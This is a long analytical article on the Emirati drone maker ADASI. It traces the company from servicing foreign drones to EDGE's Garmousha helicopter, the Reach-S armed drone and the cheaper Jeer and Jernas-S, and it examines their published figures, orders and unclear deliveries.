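# ADASI's drones: the Garmousha, the Reach-S and their successors

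## From supporting foreign drones to joining EDGE, up to 2020

Abu Dhabi Autonomous Systems Investments (ADASI) is a drone maker in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and part of EDGE, a state-owned defence group formed in November 2019. In a corporate profile, *Pioneering autonomous capabilities* (2023), ADASI says it manufactures, operates and maintains unmanned systems for air, land and sea. Manufacturing is the newest of these activities. Until 2020, the company mostly operated, maintained and sold aircraft designed by foreign firms.

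An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), which most people call a drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A loitering munition is a UAV built as a weapon. It waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Some writers use "drone" only for aircraft that return and fly again. *Clear Warning*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, favours this stricter usage, arguing that reusable drones and loitering munitions pose different threats.

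Payload is the weight a drone carries for its job, such as cameras, radar, cargo or bombs. Maximum take-off weight is the most the whole aircraft may weigh at take-off, including fuel and payload, so a heavier payload often means less fuel and a shorter flight. Drones are usually used for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Unmanned helicopters take off and land vertically (VTOL), so they need no runway. MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones are larger fixed-wing aircraft that stay up for many hours. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) gives the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 as typical examples.

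Range figures for drones need care because fuel is only one of the limits. Many drones rely on a line-of-sight link, a direct radio connection to a ground station that hills or the curve of the earth will break. A drone with fuel for a thousand kilometres may therefore have to stay within one or two hundred kilometres of its operator. Small drones have traditionally depended on such links, while only the larger MALE types had satellite control, according to *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), though compact satellite terminals are now changing that.

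### Founding and first owners

The government of Abu Dhabi announced the company on 22 February 2007 under the name Abu Dhabi UAV Investment Company. According to the announcement, carried by Al Bawaba as *The Abu Dhabi Government launches Abu Dhabi Uav INVESTMENT Company* (2007), the company would design, manufacture and service any type of UAV, fixed-wing or VTOL, with the UAE armed forces as its major client. FlightGlobal highlighted a more modest part of the plan, in-service support for drones that the armed forces already flew, and this became the company's main visible business for the next decade. Zawya's company record, *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Systems Investments Co LLC*, gives 2 August 2007 as the date of incorporation.

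The government named no parent company in February 2007, but a newspaper report of April 2009, carried by Zawya (2009), describes the firm as a unit of Tawazun Holding, a development arm of the government's Offset Programme Bureau. Offset programmes require foreign arms sellers to reinvest some of the value of their contracts in the buyer's economy. The company had taken the name ADASI in February 2009 and by April was also interested in land and sea vehicles.

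ADASI's early plans relied on foreign partners. SatNews (2009) reported that ADASI was working with Swedish, German and South Korean companies, and quoted Riad Kahwaji, the head of a Gulf military research institute, who thought the UAE might start exporting drones that year. In April 2009 the American contractor Northrop Grumman signed an agreement to exchange proprietary information with ADASI, and Northrop's regional vice-president spoke of a possible "local variant" of one of its designs. ADASI's officials declined to comment. The agreements that followed were mostly for services.

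### What ADASI did and what its partners built

The first of them came on 15 November 2011, when Insitu, an American subsidiary of Boeing, announced a partnership with ADASI. Shephard Media reported in *Insitu announces new partnership* (2011) that it covered the "support and sustainment" of two of Insitu's small surveillance drones, the ScanEagle and the Integrator.

Boeing widened the arrangement on 18 February 2013 at IDEX, Abu Dhabi's biennial arms fair. Under the new teaming agreement, ADASI would provide training, support and marketing for both drones, the ScanEagle and the Integrator, in the UAE and possibly later in the rest of the Middle East and North Africa (Boeing, 2013). The National's *Tawazun unit to manage key reconnaisance drones for Boeing* reports that ADASI teams could operate and maintain the aircraft for the UAE military and neighbouring allies, and train technicians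 and operators. They could also sell the drones outright or sell flight hours flown by ADASI crews. The ScanEagle weighed 20 kg and the Integrator 61 kg, and both were launched by catapult and could stay up for 24 hours.

At the same fair, ADASI flew another foreign aircraft over the city every day, the Camcopter S-100, an unmanned helicopter from the Austrian firm Schiebel that the UAE armed forces call Al Saber. Schiebel (2013) described ADASI as its "local cooperation partner", and ADASI's chief executive, Ali Al Yafei, said the company had been supporting Al Saber deployments on various missions. According to Schiebel, the S-100 could carry 34 kg for up to ten hours and operate 200 km from its controllers. It followed pre-programmed satellite-navigation waypoints or commands from a pilot's control unit.

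Some S-100 helicopters were built in the UAE, but the production line predates ADASI's work on them. The UAE armed forces opened a UAV research centre in 2004, which oversaw the helicopter's introduction and sponsored the plant where it was built. Lake's *In the Drone Zone* dates the first delivery to October 2005 and gives the order as 60 aircraft with options on 20 more. The total of 80 matches the figure in Minnick's *Change of UAE Management Doesn't Ground Camcopter* (2007). Schiebel's resident manager told a conference in November 2007 that Schiebel produced, assembled and tested every UAE-made aircraft in its own facilities at Al Dhafra air base. Evidence from 2013 indicates that ADASI's role was to fly and support the finished helicopters.

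On 1 April 2014, UMS, a Swiss-owned drone maker with factories in Sweden and Switzerland, chose ADASI as the exclusive regional centre for its authorised ISR training courses (Zawya, 2014). The courses ranged from "Fundamental" to "Advanced" and taught ISR tactics to military and security staff. ADASI expected the centre to be ready by the end of that year. The agreement did not involve ADASI building aircraft.

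ADASI claimed to do some engineering of its own in these years. It told customers that it could design and test "localized subsystems", and its 2014 profile mentions modifying unmanned systems, mainly by fitting them with different payloads. In 2012 it also announced a range of small aerostats, which are tethered balloons that carry sensors. So the company had engineers as well as crews and instructors, but the aircraft in its published agreements were all designed by other firms.

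### Why the UAE wanted armed drones of its own

Above all, the UAE wanted the United States to sell it a large drone that could carry weapons, and none of these aircraft was one. On the day ADASI signed with Boeing, the government announced that it was buying Predator drones from the American firm General Atomics for 722 million dirhams (about $197 million), The Express Tribune reported. The version on sale was the Predator XP, an unarmed export model. Stevenson explains in *Middle East addicted to Game of Drones* that its makers had cut its payload to satisfy the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among supplier states to restrict exports of systems that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The rule was written for missiles but also covers large drones.

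The Obama administration would not sell the UAE the armed MQ-9 Reaper. The National's 2017 article *US lawmakers ask Trump to approve armed drone sales* cites the control regime as the formal obstacle and adds that the Pentagon was uneasy about sharing the drones' military satellite technology. Dan Gettinger, a drone researcher at Bard College, told the paper that Washington also worried about how buyers would use the drones, such as for targeted strikes across borders or surveillance at home. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to President Trump asking for approval, arguing that the UAE and Jordan were already buying from China.

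The UAE was buying drones from China. IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026) lists at least nine Wing Loong I drones ordered around 2010 and at least three of the larger Wing Loong II around 2017. Both types can carry weapons. In a 2018 survey of armed drones in the region, RUSI counted at least five of each and recorded Emirati use in Libya and Yemen. It listed the UAE's locally manufactured armed drones as "None confirmed". The Chinese aircraft were a poor substitute for the Reaper. According to AIN's *STOL Predator/Sky Guardian Variant Attracts Emirati Interest* (2023), the Wing Loong IIs had to work alongside the unarmed Predators because the American sensors were so much better.

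A third route ran through Italy, and ADASI was directly involved. On 8 March 2016 the armed forces announced a contract with ADASI for eight P.1HH HammerHeads, unmanned versions of a twin-turboprop business aircraft. Piaggio Aerospace, which designed and developed them, put the value at AED1,327 million (€316 million), including training and logistics. AIN's *UAE Military Places Order for Unmanned Piaggio HammerHeads* (2016) notes that Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, owned all of Piaggio, and that ADASI's chairman, Homaid Al Shemmari, was a senior figure at Mubadala. The customer, contractor and manufacturer thus all answered to the same small circle of state institutions. A prototype crashed near Sicily in May 2016. Piaggio resumed flight tests in July 2017 and promised first deliveries for 2018, but the programme had been officially cancelled by October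 2021, as Giovanzanti (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes.

The remaining option was to build drones at home. African Aerospace's *UAE's drones gives it the Edge* presents ADASI's own drones as a response to American reluctance over the Reaper. That seems right for the strike aircraft, but it can't explain why the company was founded. In 2007, almost two years before the Obama administration took office in January 2009, Abu Dhabi announced a firm to design and manufacture UAVs. The announcement was about skills, industry and market share. Kahwaji, too, spoke in 2009 of self-reliance in defence and of exports. More likely, an industrial plan came first, and the refusals later made it more urgent and pushed it towards weapons.

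The American position softened in November 2020, when the State Department approved a possible sale of 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer relative of the Reaper, for $2.97 billion. Washington suspended the sale in 2021 after the UAE went ahead with a telecoms deal with the Chinese company Huawei. According to IISS, as of March 2026 the UAE had received unarmed versions of the MQ-9 and was still negotiating for armed ones.

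### From Tawazun to EDGE

Between Tawazun and EDGE, ADASI belonged to the Emirates Defence Industries Company (EDIC), which short histories of ADASI tend to leave out. Mubadala and Tawazun launched EDIC on 2 December 2014 to bring their defence businesses together, according to an official statement in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Announces Launch of Integrated Defense Firm* (2014). EDIC began with eleven companies and added ADASI on 21 February 2015, in a second group of five. The press release carried by Zawya (2015) lists ADASI among the subsidiaries coming from Tawazun, which therefore kept an interest in it through its part in EDIC. Al Shemmari also chaired EDIC. The HammerHead contract dates from ADASI's time under EDIC.

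EDGE replaced that arrangement on 5 November 2019. Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, inaugurated the group, which combined more than 25 entities from three state-backed groups (EDIC, Tawazun Holding and Emirates Advanced Investments Group) and elsewhere. ADASI joined EDGE's Platforms & Systems division.

The new chief executive, Faisal Al Bannai, came from outside the arms business, having founded a telecoms retailer and the cybersecurity contractor DarkMatter. In the launch statement from EDGE (2019), he gave the group a mandate to "disrupt an antiquated military industry generally stifled by red tape" by getting products to market faster and at lower prices. In a speech that day, which Valpolini reported in *The UAE stay at the EDGE*, he cited the recent use of commercial drones against oil facilities and said that systems costing less than $10,000 had threatened the world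 economy. Two such attacks in September had temporarily stopped more than half of the output of Saudi Aramco, the world's largest crude exporter.

Al Bannai also wanted defence sovereignty, which he narrowed to "very specific critical defence capabilities" in an interview with Warner for *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology*. He wanted EDGE to export, and to give the country a base of knowledge to build on "after the last barrel of oil" (Cranny-Evans, 2019). He told Warner that EDGE was investing heavily in autonomy for drones, cars, ships and package delivery. "Autonomous is autonomous", he said, although a machine that steers itself along a route differs from a weapon that selects its own target. These were plans for a group only a few weeks old, but they help to explain why ADASI, which had spent years servicing other people's drones, now came under pressure to sell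 its own.

ADASI also continued its older business with foreign drones. On 24 February 2020, at the UMEX unmanned-systems exhibition in Abu Dhabi, Al Yafei announced a contract worth AED234 million, about $64 million, to supply new Camcopter S-100s to the UAE armed forces. The contract also covered logistics, engineering support and training, according to EDGE's *ADASI Awarded AED234 Million Contract to Supply New Camcopter S-100 UAVs* (2020). EDGE did not disclose how many helicopters the contract covered or where Schiebel would build them, and its release does not name Schiebel. IISS's table of Gulf drone purchases lists the UAE as the source country for this order, although only the seller was Emirati and the design was foreign. The day before the announcement, ADASI had launched its own unmanned helicopter, the Garmousha, which Janes later described as similar to the S-100.

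## The Garmousha unmanned helicopter, 2020 to 2026

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's deputy prime minister, unveiled the Garmousha on 23 February 2020, the opening day of UMEX. The launch release, EDGE's *H.H. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan Unveils First UAE-Made ADASI 'Garmousha'* (2020), mentions "a deal with the General Headquarters" of the armed forces but gives no price or number of aircraft. It is unclear whether the headquarters was buying helicopters or paying for their development. Al Yafei told Helou (2020), in *Meet Garmousha*, that the client list was confidential and that talks with foreign buyers were at an early stage.

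The helicopter is named after a kind of falcon, and EDGE now spells the name Garmoosha. Al Bannai called it one of EDGE's "anchor products" in an interview for *UAE's first locally-made drone unveiled at Umex* (Warner, 2020), which reported that EDGE would design all its future drones, big or small, on the same technology platform. Its main job was surveillance, so that armed forces could save their crewed helicopters for critical missions. EDGE also suggested using it to check gas pipelines for leaks, survey infrastructure, and carry out search and rescue.

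### What the figures mean

All the published performance figures come from the maker. They improved between the launch and early 2023, when an ADASI spokesperson gave Janes a new set (Parakala, 2023), and have barely changed since. The latest set is in EDGE's February 2025 product list (EDGE, 2025).

| | EDGE, February 2020 | Parakala, April 2023 | EDGE, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | about 100 kg | up to 120 kg | about 120 kg |
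| Endurance | 6 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours, including a 30-minute reserve |
| Range | 150 km | 150 km (data link) | 150 km |
| Maximum take-off weight | not given | 550 kg | 540 kg |
| Top speed | not given | 150 km/h | 150 km/h |
| Engine | diesel | 130 hp piston | not given |

An undated Army Recognition profile repeats the 2020 figures for payload and endurance and gives a take-off weight of 500 kg. The helicopter therefore seems to have gained about 50 kg during development, some of it presumably from the extra payload and fuel.

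The 150 km figure is the range of the line-of-sight radio link, as Parakala's report makes clear. It cannot be the distance the Garmousha can fly on its fuel, because the helicopter would cover that in an hour at top speed. The helicopter must also fly high enough to keep the link. Over flat ground, a radio signal reaches roughly 4.12 × √h kilometres, where h is the aircraft's height in metres, so at 150 km from a ground-level antenna the minimum height is about 1,300 m. The minimum is slightly lower if the ground station has a mast, and higher if there are hills in the way.

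On EDGE's figures, the Garmousha could spend about five and a half hours watching a stretch of coast 150 km from its base. Flying there and back at its top speed of 150 km/h would take two of its eight hours, and half an hour is reserve. That estimate is optimistic, because aircraft burn more fuel at top speed than at an economical cruise, and makers normally quote endurance for the latter. If the helicopter flew out and back at 100 km/h instead, the trips would take three hours and leave four and a half on station. Hovering would shorten that further, because a helicopter needs more power to hover than to fly forward at moderate speed.

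Endurance also depends on payload. EDGE lists the Garmousha's 120 kg payload and eight-hour endurance together but does not say that it can manage both on one flight. Carrying a payload can shorten a flight greatly. For the HT-100, a smaller helicopter from EDGE's Swiss company Anavia, EDGE lists a maximum endurance of five hours, while Janes gives one hour with a 55 kg payload.

According to Army Recognition, customers get the Garmousha as a set of two aircraft with a control shelter and a transport shelter, which both fit in a C-130 cargo plane. Two aircraft could in principle keep a constant watch on that coast by taking turns. With five and a half hours on station per flight, each would have three and a half hours on the ground between flights for refuelling and repairs. With four and a half hours on station, it would have only an hour and a half. Each aircraft also needs two pilots,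 a payload operator and two technicians.

### Cameras and radar

The helicopter's basic sensor is a turret under the fuselage with a daylight camera and an infrared camera, which detects heat and so works in the dark. Motors in the turret cancel out the aircraft's vibration and turning, which would otherwise blur the picture from a long lens. ADASI's spokesperson told Parakala that customers could fit the MX-10 or MX-15 turrets from L3Harris Wescam, the Argos from the German firm Hensoldt, a radar, or lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

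Cloud and thick dust block these cameras' view, but radar works through both. Gairola (2025) reported in *IDEX 2025* that ADASI signed a contract with the Turkish company Meteksan at the IDEX fair in February 2025 to fit its Milsar radar to the Garmousha. Milsar has one mode for imaging the ground and another for detecting objects moving across it.

The first is synthetic aperture radar. An ordinary radar small enough for a drone has poor resolution across its beam. With a wavelength of 2 cm and an antenna half a metre long (illustrative figures, not Milsar's own), the beam is about 600 m wide at a distance of 15 km, and objects within that width at the same distance blur together. A synthetic aperture radar records echoes from many points along the flight path, and a computer combines them as if they had all reached one antenna as long as the distance flown. In theory, this can resolve detail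 as small as half the length of the real antenna, or 25 cm in this example. In the "stripmap" setting, the radar maps a long band of ground beside the flight path. In "spotlight", it keeps its beam on one place for longer, which gives a finer picture for identifying objects or comparing the scene with an earlier image. The method depends on the aircraft's movement, so a Garmousha can't use it while hovering.

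The other mode, moving-target indication, compares successive echoes and discards those that look like fixed ground. The remaining echoes come mostly from traffic, such as trucks or boats, which the radar can then track. The modes complement each other because synthetic aperture images smear or misplace moving vehicles. For a helicopter meant to patrol coasts and borders, this is probably the most useful addition since the launch.

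### Trials and orders

In February 2023, three years after the launch, ADASI demonstrated the Garmousha to several Middle Eastern armed forces, including the UAE Navy. The spokesperson told Parakala that this was part of continuing field trials around Abu Dhabi for an undisclosed Emirati customer. By August the company had told Janes that the helicopter was in "full-rate production", again for a customer it would not name. In *UAE's Edge reveals UAV testing facility*, Binnie also identified a Garmousha flying in an EDGE video of a demonstration for a Brazilian naval delegation on the island of Abu al-Abyad.

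At the Dubai Airshow on 16 November 2023, EDGE announced the first Garmousha order with a stated price, a contract worth AED239 million (about $65 million) to supply the UAE's Ministry of Defence. Binnie noted in *Edge announces Emirati UAV orders* that Tawazun appeared to confirm the contract by listing an ADASI contract of the same value for unidentified helicopters. Full-rate production seems to have begun before this order was announced. Either the 2020 General Headquarters deal already covered some aircraft, or the 2023 contract formalised an arrangement that both sides had already been following for some time.

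EDGE did not say how many helicopters the ministry was buying. The contract also covers logistics support, training and spare parts, according to EDGE's release. Later Emirati orders allow a rough guess at the number. In January 2026 the UAE agreed to pay an average of AED8.7 million for each HT-100, which is much lighter than the Garmousha, and AED15.2 million for each HT-750, which is about twice as heavy. If the Garmousha's price falls between the two, AED239 million would buy between 15 and 27 aircraft. The contracts may include different amounts of support, so the real number could well lie outside that range.

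Neither EDGE nor the defence press appears to have reported a delivery since the order, or any use of the Garmousha in service. IISS wrote in March 2026 that smaller Emirati drones had entered service, but that it remained uncertain whether the country's industry could deliver more complex ones. It did not place the Garmousha in either group. The lack of reports is weak evidence of failure, because the UAE publishes little about what its forces fly, and some Garmoushas may be flying with the armed forces today. The helicopter was still in EDGE's product list in February 2025, and ADASI is unlikely to have bought a radar integration for an aircraft it had given up.

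### How Emirati is it?

Schiebel had assembled Camcopter S-100s at Al Dhafra more than a decade earlier, so "first UAE-made" is wrong if it means the first drone built in the country. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about ADASI's own products.

Janes described the Garmousha as similar to the S-100, but the differences in weight and payload suggest that it is not a straight copy. Binnie calculated that the Garmousha is more than twice as heavy, and its 120 kg payload is about three and a half times what Schiebel quoted for the S-100 in 2013. The S-100 had longer endurance and a longer-range link. Some likeness in layout and purpose would be expected, since ADASI had spent years supporting the S-100 for the same armed forces. It is harder to judge how much of the design came from ADASI's own engineers, because EDGE has published almost nothing about the development.

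The sensors are foreign. L3Harris Wescam is the Canadian arm of an American company, Hensoldt is German and Meteksan is Turkish. Any of their governments could in principle hold up an export licence, and EDGE's founders said they wanted to reduce this kind of dependence.

EDGE has not named the maker of the original engine, and its descriptions of the engine have changed. The launch release describes a "low-consumption diesel engine", but Al Yafei told Helou the same week that diesel was an additional option. By November 2023 EDGE was calling it a "low-consumption fuel engine", which does not specify the type of fuel.

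ADASI has since ordered a domestic engine that might suit the Garmousha. According to EDGE's *POWERTECH Secures First P145i UAV Engine Order* (20 March 2025), ADASI placed the first order for the P145i, a piston engine from Powertech, EDGE's propulsion company. The P145i is a six-cylinder two-stroke that produces 145 hp, slightly more than the Garmousha's 130 hp. The announcement doesn't give the quantity or name the aircraft. EDGE's product list offers the engine for MALE drones "and other light aerial vehicles", so ADASI more likely ordered it for one of its fixed-wing aircraft. The standard version is also air-cooled, which suits a hovering helicopter poorly unless a fan blows air over the cylinders. However, EDGE's *POWERTECH* page says the company makes engines for rotary-wing drones and lists a "P145i WC", where the letters may stand for water-cooled. The Garmousha could therefore be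 a user of the engine, but nobody has confirmed this.

The P145i can't have powered the helicopter that ADASI demonstrated in February 2023, because Powertech began work only in late 2023, according to Defcros News' *Dubai Airshow 2025* (2025), a rewrite of a trade-magazine article. According to the same account, Powertech's piston engines are produced in Italy for now, with most manufacturing outsourced, so using the P145i would make the Garmousha only somewhat more Emirati.

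### The larger orders for Anavia's helicopters

In November 2023, the month of the Garmousha contract, EDGE bought 52% of Anavia. On 25 January 2024 it announced that the Ministry of Defence had ordered 200 of Anavia's HT-100 and HT-750 helicopters. The value of the order was undisclosed, according to Shephard Media's *UAE orders 200 EDGE uncrewed cargo and ISR helicopters*. The larger HT-750 was still at an early stage. When *UMEX 2024* (Kalra, 2024) reported the order, EDGE had no technical data on the HT-750 to offer. Anavia's founders later told Janes (2025) that they had begun concept work on it in the last quarter of 2023 and development in the first quarter of 2024. The company showed a full-size model at IDEX in February 2025.

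Two more contracts followed at UMEX in January 2026, one for 92 HT-750s worth AED1.396 billion and one for 76 HT-100s worth AED661 million. Together they cover 168 helicopters and are worth about AED2.06 billion ($560 million). EDGE (2026) called this one of the largest orders in the world for autonomous aircraft, but did not explain what had become of the earlier order for 200. Binnie (2026), in *UMEX 2026*, does not mention the earlier order.

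It is unclear whether the second set replaces the first. The 2024 announcement had no price and covered an aircraft still at the concept stage, so it looks like a framework that the ministry later turned into firm contracts. But FlightGlobal reported that the UAE had previously awarded a development and production contract for an "initial buy" of HT-100s, so at least some of the 2026 aircraft may be additional. Both could be true, with a first batch of HT-100s under the old contract and the rest under the new ones. Replacement, in whole or in part, seems more likely than a fleet of 368, and adding the two figures together would require better evidence.

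The 2026 contracts are worth more than eight times the Garmousha's only priced order, and they cover a smaller and a larger helicopter that could both compete with it. The HT-100 has a take-off weight of only 120 kg, but it can do much of the same surveillance with a light camera. The HT-750 weighs 1,150 kg and can lift 750 kg of payload and fuel combined. Binnie puts its endurance at four hours with a 500 kg payload, which leaves at most 250 kg for fuel. At that rate of consumption, an HT-750 carrying the Garmousha's 120 kg payload would have fuel for about ten hours, longer than the endurance claimed for the Garmousha. The HT-750 is also faster, at 222 km/h. These too are the maker's figures, and the HT-750 is a much newer aircraft.

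In September 2026, EDGE announced that six of Anavia's naval HT-100s had passed their factory acceptance trials and been delivered to the Angolan Navy (EDGE, 2026).

The Garmousha could keep a role as a mid-sized radar carrier, and the UAE may order more without announcing it. But the ministry has put most of its known spending on unmanned helicopters into Swiss designs, which Anavia is to produce. This departs from the 2020 plan, in which the Garmousha was to supply the technology for everything that came after it.

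## The Reach-S and the cheaper drones that replaced it, 2021 to 2026

EDGE changed its plans for fixed-wing drones just as sharply. Its main project was the Reach-S, one of the first MALE drones made in the UAE, which can both watch and bomb a target. Halcon, EDGE's guided-weapons company, showed a full-scale model at the Dubai Airshow in November 2021. By November 2023, Advanced Concepts, a new EDGE design unit, was responsible for development, while ADASI was to oversee production and deliver the aircraft to the UAE armed forces, according to EDGE Group's *EDGE Receives Order from the UAE Ministry of Defence for 100 REACH-S* (2023). ADASI's role was therefore mainly manufacturing, and it is unclear whether its engineers helped design the aircraft.

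The Reach-S is 5.5 m long and has a 12 m wingspan. Two booms run back from the wings to hold the tail, and a Rotax 912 piston engine drives a propeller behind the fuselage. Osborne's *UAE Orders Domestically Developed Reach-S UAS* noted its resemblance to the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which has the same twin-boom layout. According to Airforce Technology, the drone has backup flight controls and power supplies, so a single fault should not bring it down.

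EDGE Group's *REACH-S* gives a maximum take-off weight of 640 kg, a payload of 120 kg, a cruising speed of 150 km/h and an endurance of 24 hours. Some earlier reports give the weight as 600 kg. The drone can fly up to 200 km from its ground station. To keep a line-of-sight link at that distance over flat ground, it would have to stay above about 2,400 m. Its ceiling is 22,000 ft (6,700 m).

### Surveillance and light ground attack

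For surveillance, the Reach-S carries a turret with daylight and infrared cameras under its fuselage, and its long endurance suits it to borders and coasts. For attack, Halcon's 2021 model had four Desert Sting-16 (DS-16) bombs under its wings (Parakala, 2021, *Dubai Airshow 2021*). Halcon also makes the bombs.

The DS-16 is a metre-long glide bomb with small wings and no engine. It weighs 23 kg, including a 15 kg warhead, according to EDR Magazine's *Inside EDGE*. The basic version steers by satellite navigation and by sensors that measure its own movement. Its stated accuracy is 10 m, meaning that half of the bombs should land within that distance of the aim point. A 10 m miss is large for such a small warhead, especially against an armoured vehicle, and satellite guidance alone can't follow a moving target.

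Laser guidance deals with both problems. The drone's crew points a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE Group integrates Desert Sting 16 guided-glide munition on Baykar Bayraktar TB2* describes a DS-16 that combines the two methods. Halcon says a laser improves the accuracy of some of its larger bombs from 10 m to 3 m.

EDR Magazine gives the DS-16 a maximum range of 16 km and a release altitude of 30,000 ft, which is higher than the Reach-S can fly. If the 16 km range requires that altitude and shrinks in proportion to height, a bomb dropped from 22,000 ft would glide about 12 km. The drone would then have to fly within range of many air-defence missiles, so it is better suited to attacking armed groups than well-equipped armies.

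Four bombs may also be too heavy. They weigh 23 kg each, or 92 kg together, which leaves 28 kg of the 120 kg payload for a camera turret. EDGE tested the drone with a 50 kg dummy turret. If EDGE counts the turret as payload, a drone with a 50 kg turret could carry three bombs, or two if it needs the same load under each wing.

### Flight and weapon tests

In November 2021 Parakala reported that the Reach-S design was at an early stage and that the first flight was at least a year away. Accounts of when it first flew conflict. Aviation Week's *IDEX*, written for the Abu Dhabi arms fair of February 2023, puts the first flight just two weeks earlier. Citing a company official, the same article also reports four flights by the Hunter-S between 7 and 11 November, the first lasting around four hours. The Hunter-S was a small tube-launched loitering munition, for which four hours seems very long,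 so the article probably means the Reach-S. In that case the Reach-S first flew in November 2022.

Those early flights tested only whether the aircraft flew properly, with a dummy turret in place of the cameras. Aviation Week reported that the next step was to begin fitting weapons. But at the same fair, EDGE was showing a video of a Reach-S prototype taking off and dropping what looked like a Desert Sting bomb. Binnie later identified the runway as the one on Abu al-Abyad, an island about 60 km southwest of Abu Dhabi city. Both accounts could be right, because a drone can carry and drop a test bomb long before its computers can pass the bomb a target.

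The reports from November 2023 also conflict on whether the weapons campaign was finished. Saeed Al Mansoori, the head of Advanced Concepts, said that EDGE had completed "two flight tests and a weapon release campaign". Osborne reported that the weapons campaign had only begun. Faisal Al Bannai, by then EDGE's chairman, told Osborne that the project had gone from first sketches to dropping live munitions in 36 months.

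Al Mansoori also said that the team was preparing for a long-endurance flight, but EDGE does not appear to have published a result. The longest Reach-S flight with a published duration is therefore the four-hour one, if that aircraft was a Reach-S, and the 24-hour endurance is best treated as a design figure.

### The order for 100 aircraft

On 16 November 2023, alongside the Garmousha order, EDGE announced that the UAE armed forces had ordered 100 Reach-S drones. It called the order the first of its kind for fixed-wing drones made in the UAE, but did not say what it was worth. Binnie noticed that Tawazun, which handles procurement for the armed forces, did not appear to list the contract, although it listed one that matched the Garmousha order.

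Size is unlikely to explain the omission. In an interview for *IDEX 2023* (Binnie, 2023), Al Bannai priced a single Reach-S without its ground station at $1.1 million and said that EDGE was close to "a very large order". A hundred aircraft at that price would cost $110 million, or about AED400 million, well above the AED239 million for the Garmousha. Binnie also reported that when the ministry ordered Anavia's helicopters in January 2026, Tawazun announced both contracts with their values.

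Tawazun may have left the Reach-S out for secrecy, or recorded it in a form outsiders could not recognise. The agreement may also have been looser than a normal production contract. Advanced Concepts was still developing the aircraft and had yet to make the long-endurance flight, so it would have been early to commit to 100. EDGE's next actions also suggest that the terms were flexible.

On the day of the order, ADASI also made a "multi-million US$ deal" with Yahsat, an Emirati satellite operator, to equip the Reach-S with satellite communications (Yahsat, 2023). The link would let the drone fly beyond the 200 km range of the ground station's radio, leaving fuel as the main limit. A Reach-S cruising for 24 hours would cover 3,600 km, so on paper it could fly to a target 1,200 km away, stay over it for eight hours and return.

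It is unclear whether any Reach-S flew with Yahsat's equipment. EDGE's own announcement that day mentioned only the 200 km range, and Osborne described the control system as line-of-sight. The satellite link may have been an option for some aircraft or a later upgrade. Neither company seems to have explained what happened to the agreement after EDGE decided to supply a different drone.

### "We are killing the Reach-S"

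At the IDEX fair in February 2025, Al Bannai told Binnie that the armed forces would receive a new drone, the Jeer, instead of the Reach-S. "We are killing the Reach-S, along with every other product in the market," he said. The Jeer would cost $499,000 and have the "same payload" and "same envelope", which usually means the speeds and heights at which an aircraft can fly. Deliveries would start at the end of 2025, on the schedule already agreed for the Reach-S.

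According to Al Bannai, EDGE went to the client with "a change of plan" and told it which product it would get. A military customer that had tested and specified one aircraft would not normally accept another so easily. Perhaps the ministry had ordered a capability at a certain price and cared little which aircraft provided it, or perhaps most of the original order was not yet binding.

The Jeer was a separate design rather than a stripped-down Reach-S. Kalra described a prototype with swept-back wings and canards, which are small wings near the nose that do some of the work of a normal tail. It carried two DS-16s and had attachment points for more. Janes put its four-cylinder turbocharged engine at 100 to 120 hp. Aviation Week gives the Reach-S 110 hp, so the saving probably didn't come from a much smaller engine.

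Eleven months later, EDGE's chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, told Barton (2026), in *DIMDEX 2026*, that the successor was now called the Jernas-S and had "20% the acquisition cost of a Reach-S". He also said that EDGE still offered the Reach-S, so Al Bannai had not completely discontinued it. Barton's report does not mention the Jeer or any delivery.

The Jernas-S could well be the Jeer with a new name and some changes, though EDGE does not appear to have explained how the two are related. EDGE presented both as cheaper replacements for the Reach-S, and both carry the DS-16. EDGE Group's *JERNAS-S* lists a turbocharged four-cylinder engine of 115 hp, which is within the range that Janes estimated for the Jeer. However, the Jernas-S has a payload of 155 kg, while Al Bannai said that the Jeer had the same payload as the Reach-S, which carries 120 kg.

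The prices also seem to conflict, though they could belong to one aircraft. If Al Marar's 20% referred to the $1.1 million price of a basic Reach-S, a Jernas-S would cost about $220,000, less than half the price of a Jeer. But "acquisition cost" can include ground stations, spare parts and training. If a Reach-S cost about $2.5 million with those included, 20% would be almost exactly the Jeer's $499,000. EDGE has published no such figure for the Reach-S.

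Neither EDGE nor the defence press seems to have reported a delivery of the Reach-S, the Jeer or the Jernas-S to the UAE armed forces, although the UAE could have received some without announcing it. The promised start date has passed, and it is unclear which of the three now fills the order for 100.

The armed forces have a working aircraft of the same class as the Reach-S, the Bayraktar TB2. An EDGE video of 31 December 2025 showed one, almost certainly at Liwa Air Base in the west of the country. In January 2026 Al Marar told Barton that EDGE had finished integrating the DS-16 on the TB2, so the bomb, which Halcon first showed under the Reach-S, can go into service without that drone.

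### Price against time in the air

Judging by EDGE's figures, the Jernas-S seems to have been made cheaper at the expense of endurance. The last two rows of the table are estimates. The first is 20% of the basic Reach-S price, and the second is the flying time left after a trip to and from a target 200 km away at the listed cruising speed.

| | Reach-S | Jeer | Jernas-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 640 kg | not given | 630 kg |
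| Payload | 120 kg | same as Reach-S | 155 kg |
| Cruising speed | 150 km/h | not given | 220 km/h |
| Ceiling | 22,000 ft | not given | 24,000 ft |
| Endurance | 24 hours | not given | 15 hours (10 with full payload) |
| Stated price | $1.1 million | $499,000 | "20%" of a Reach-S |
| Estimated price | – | – | about $220,000 |
| Estimated time over the target | about 21 hours | – | about 13 hours (8 with full payload) |

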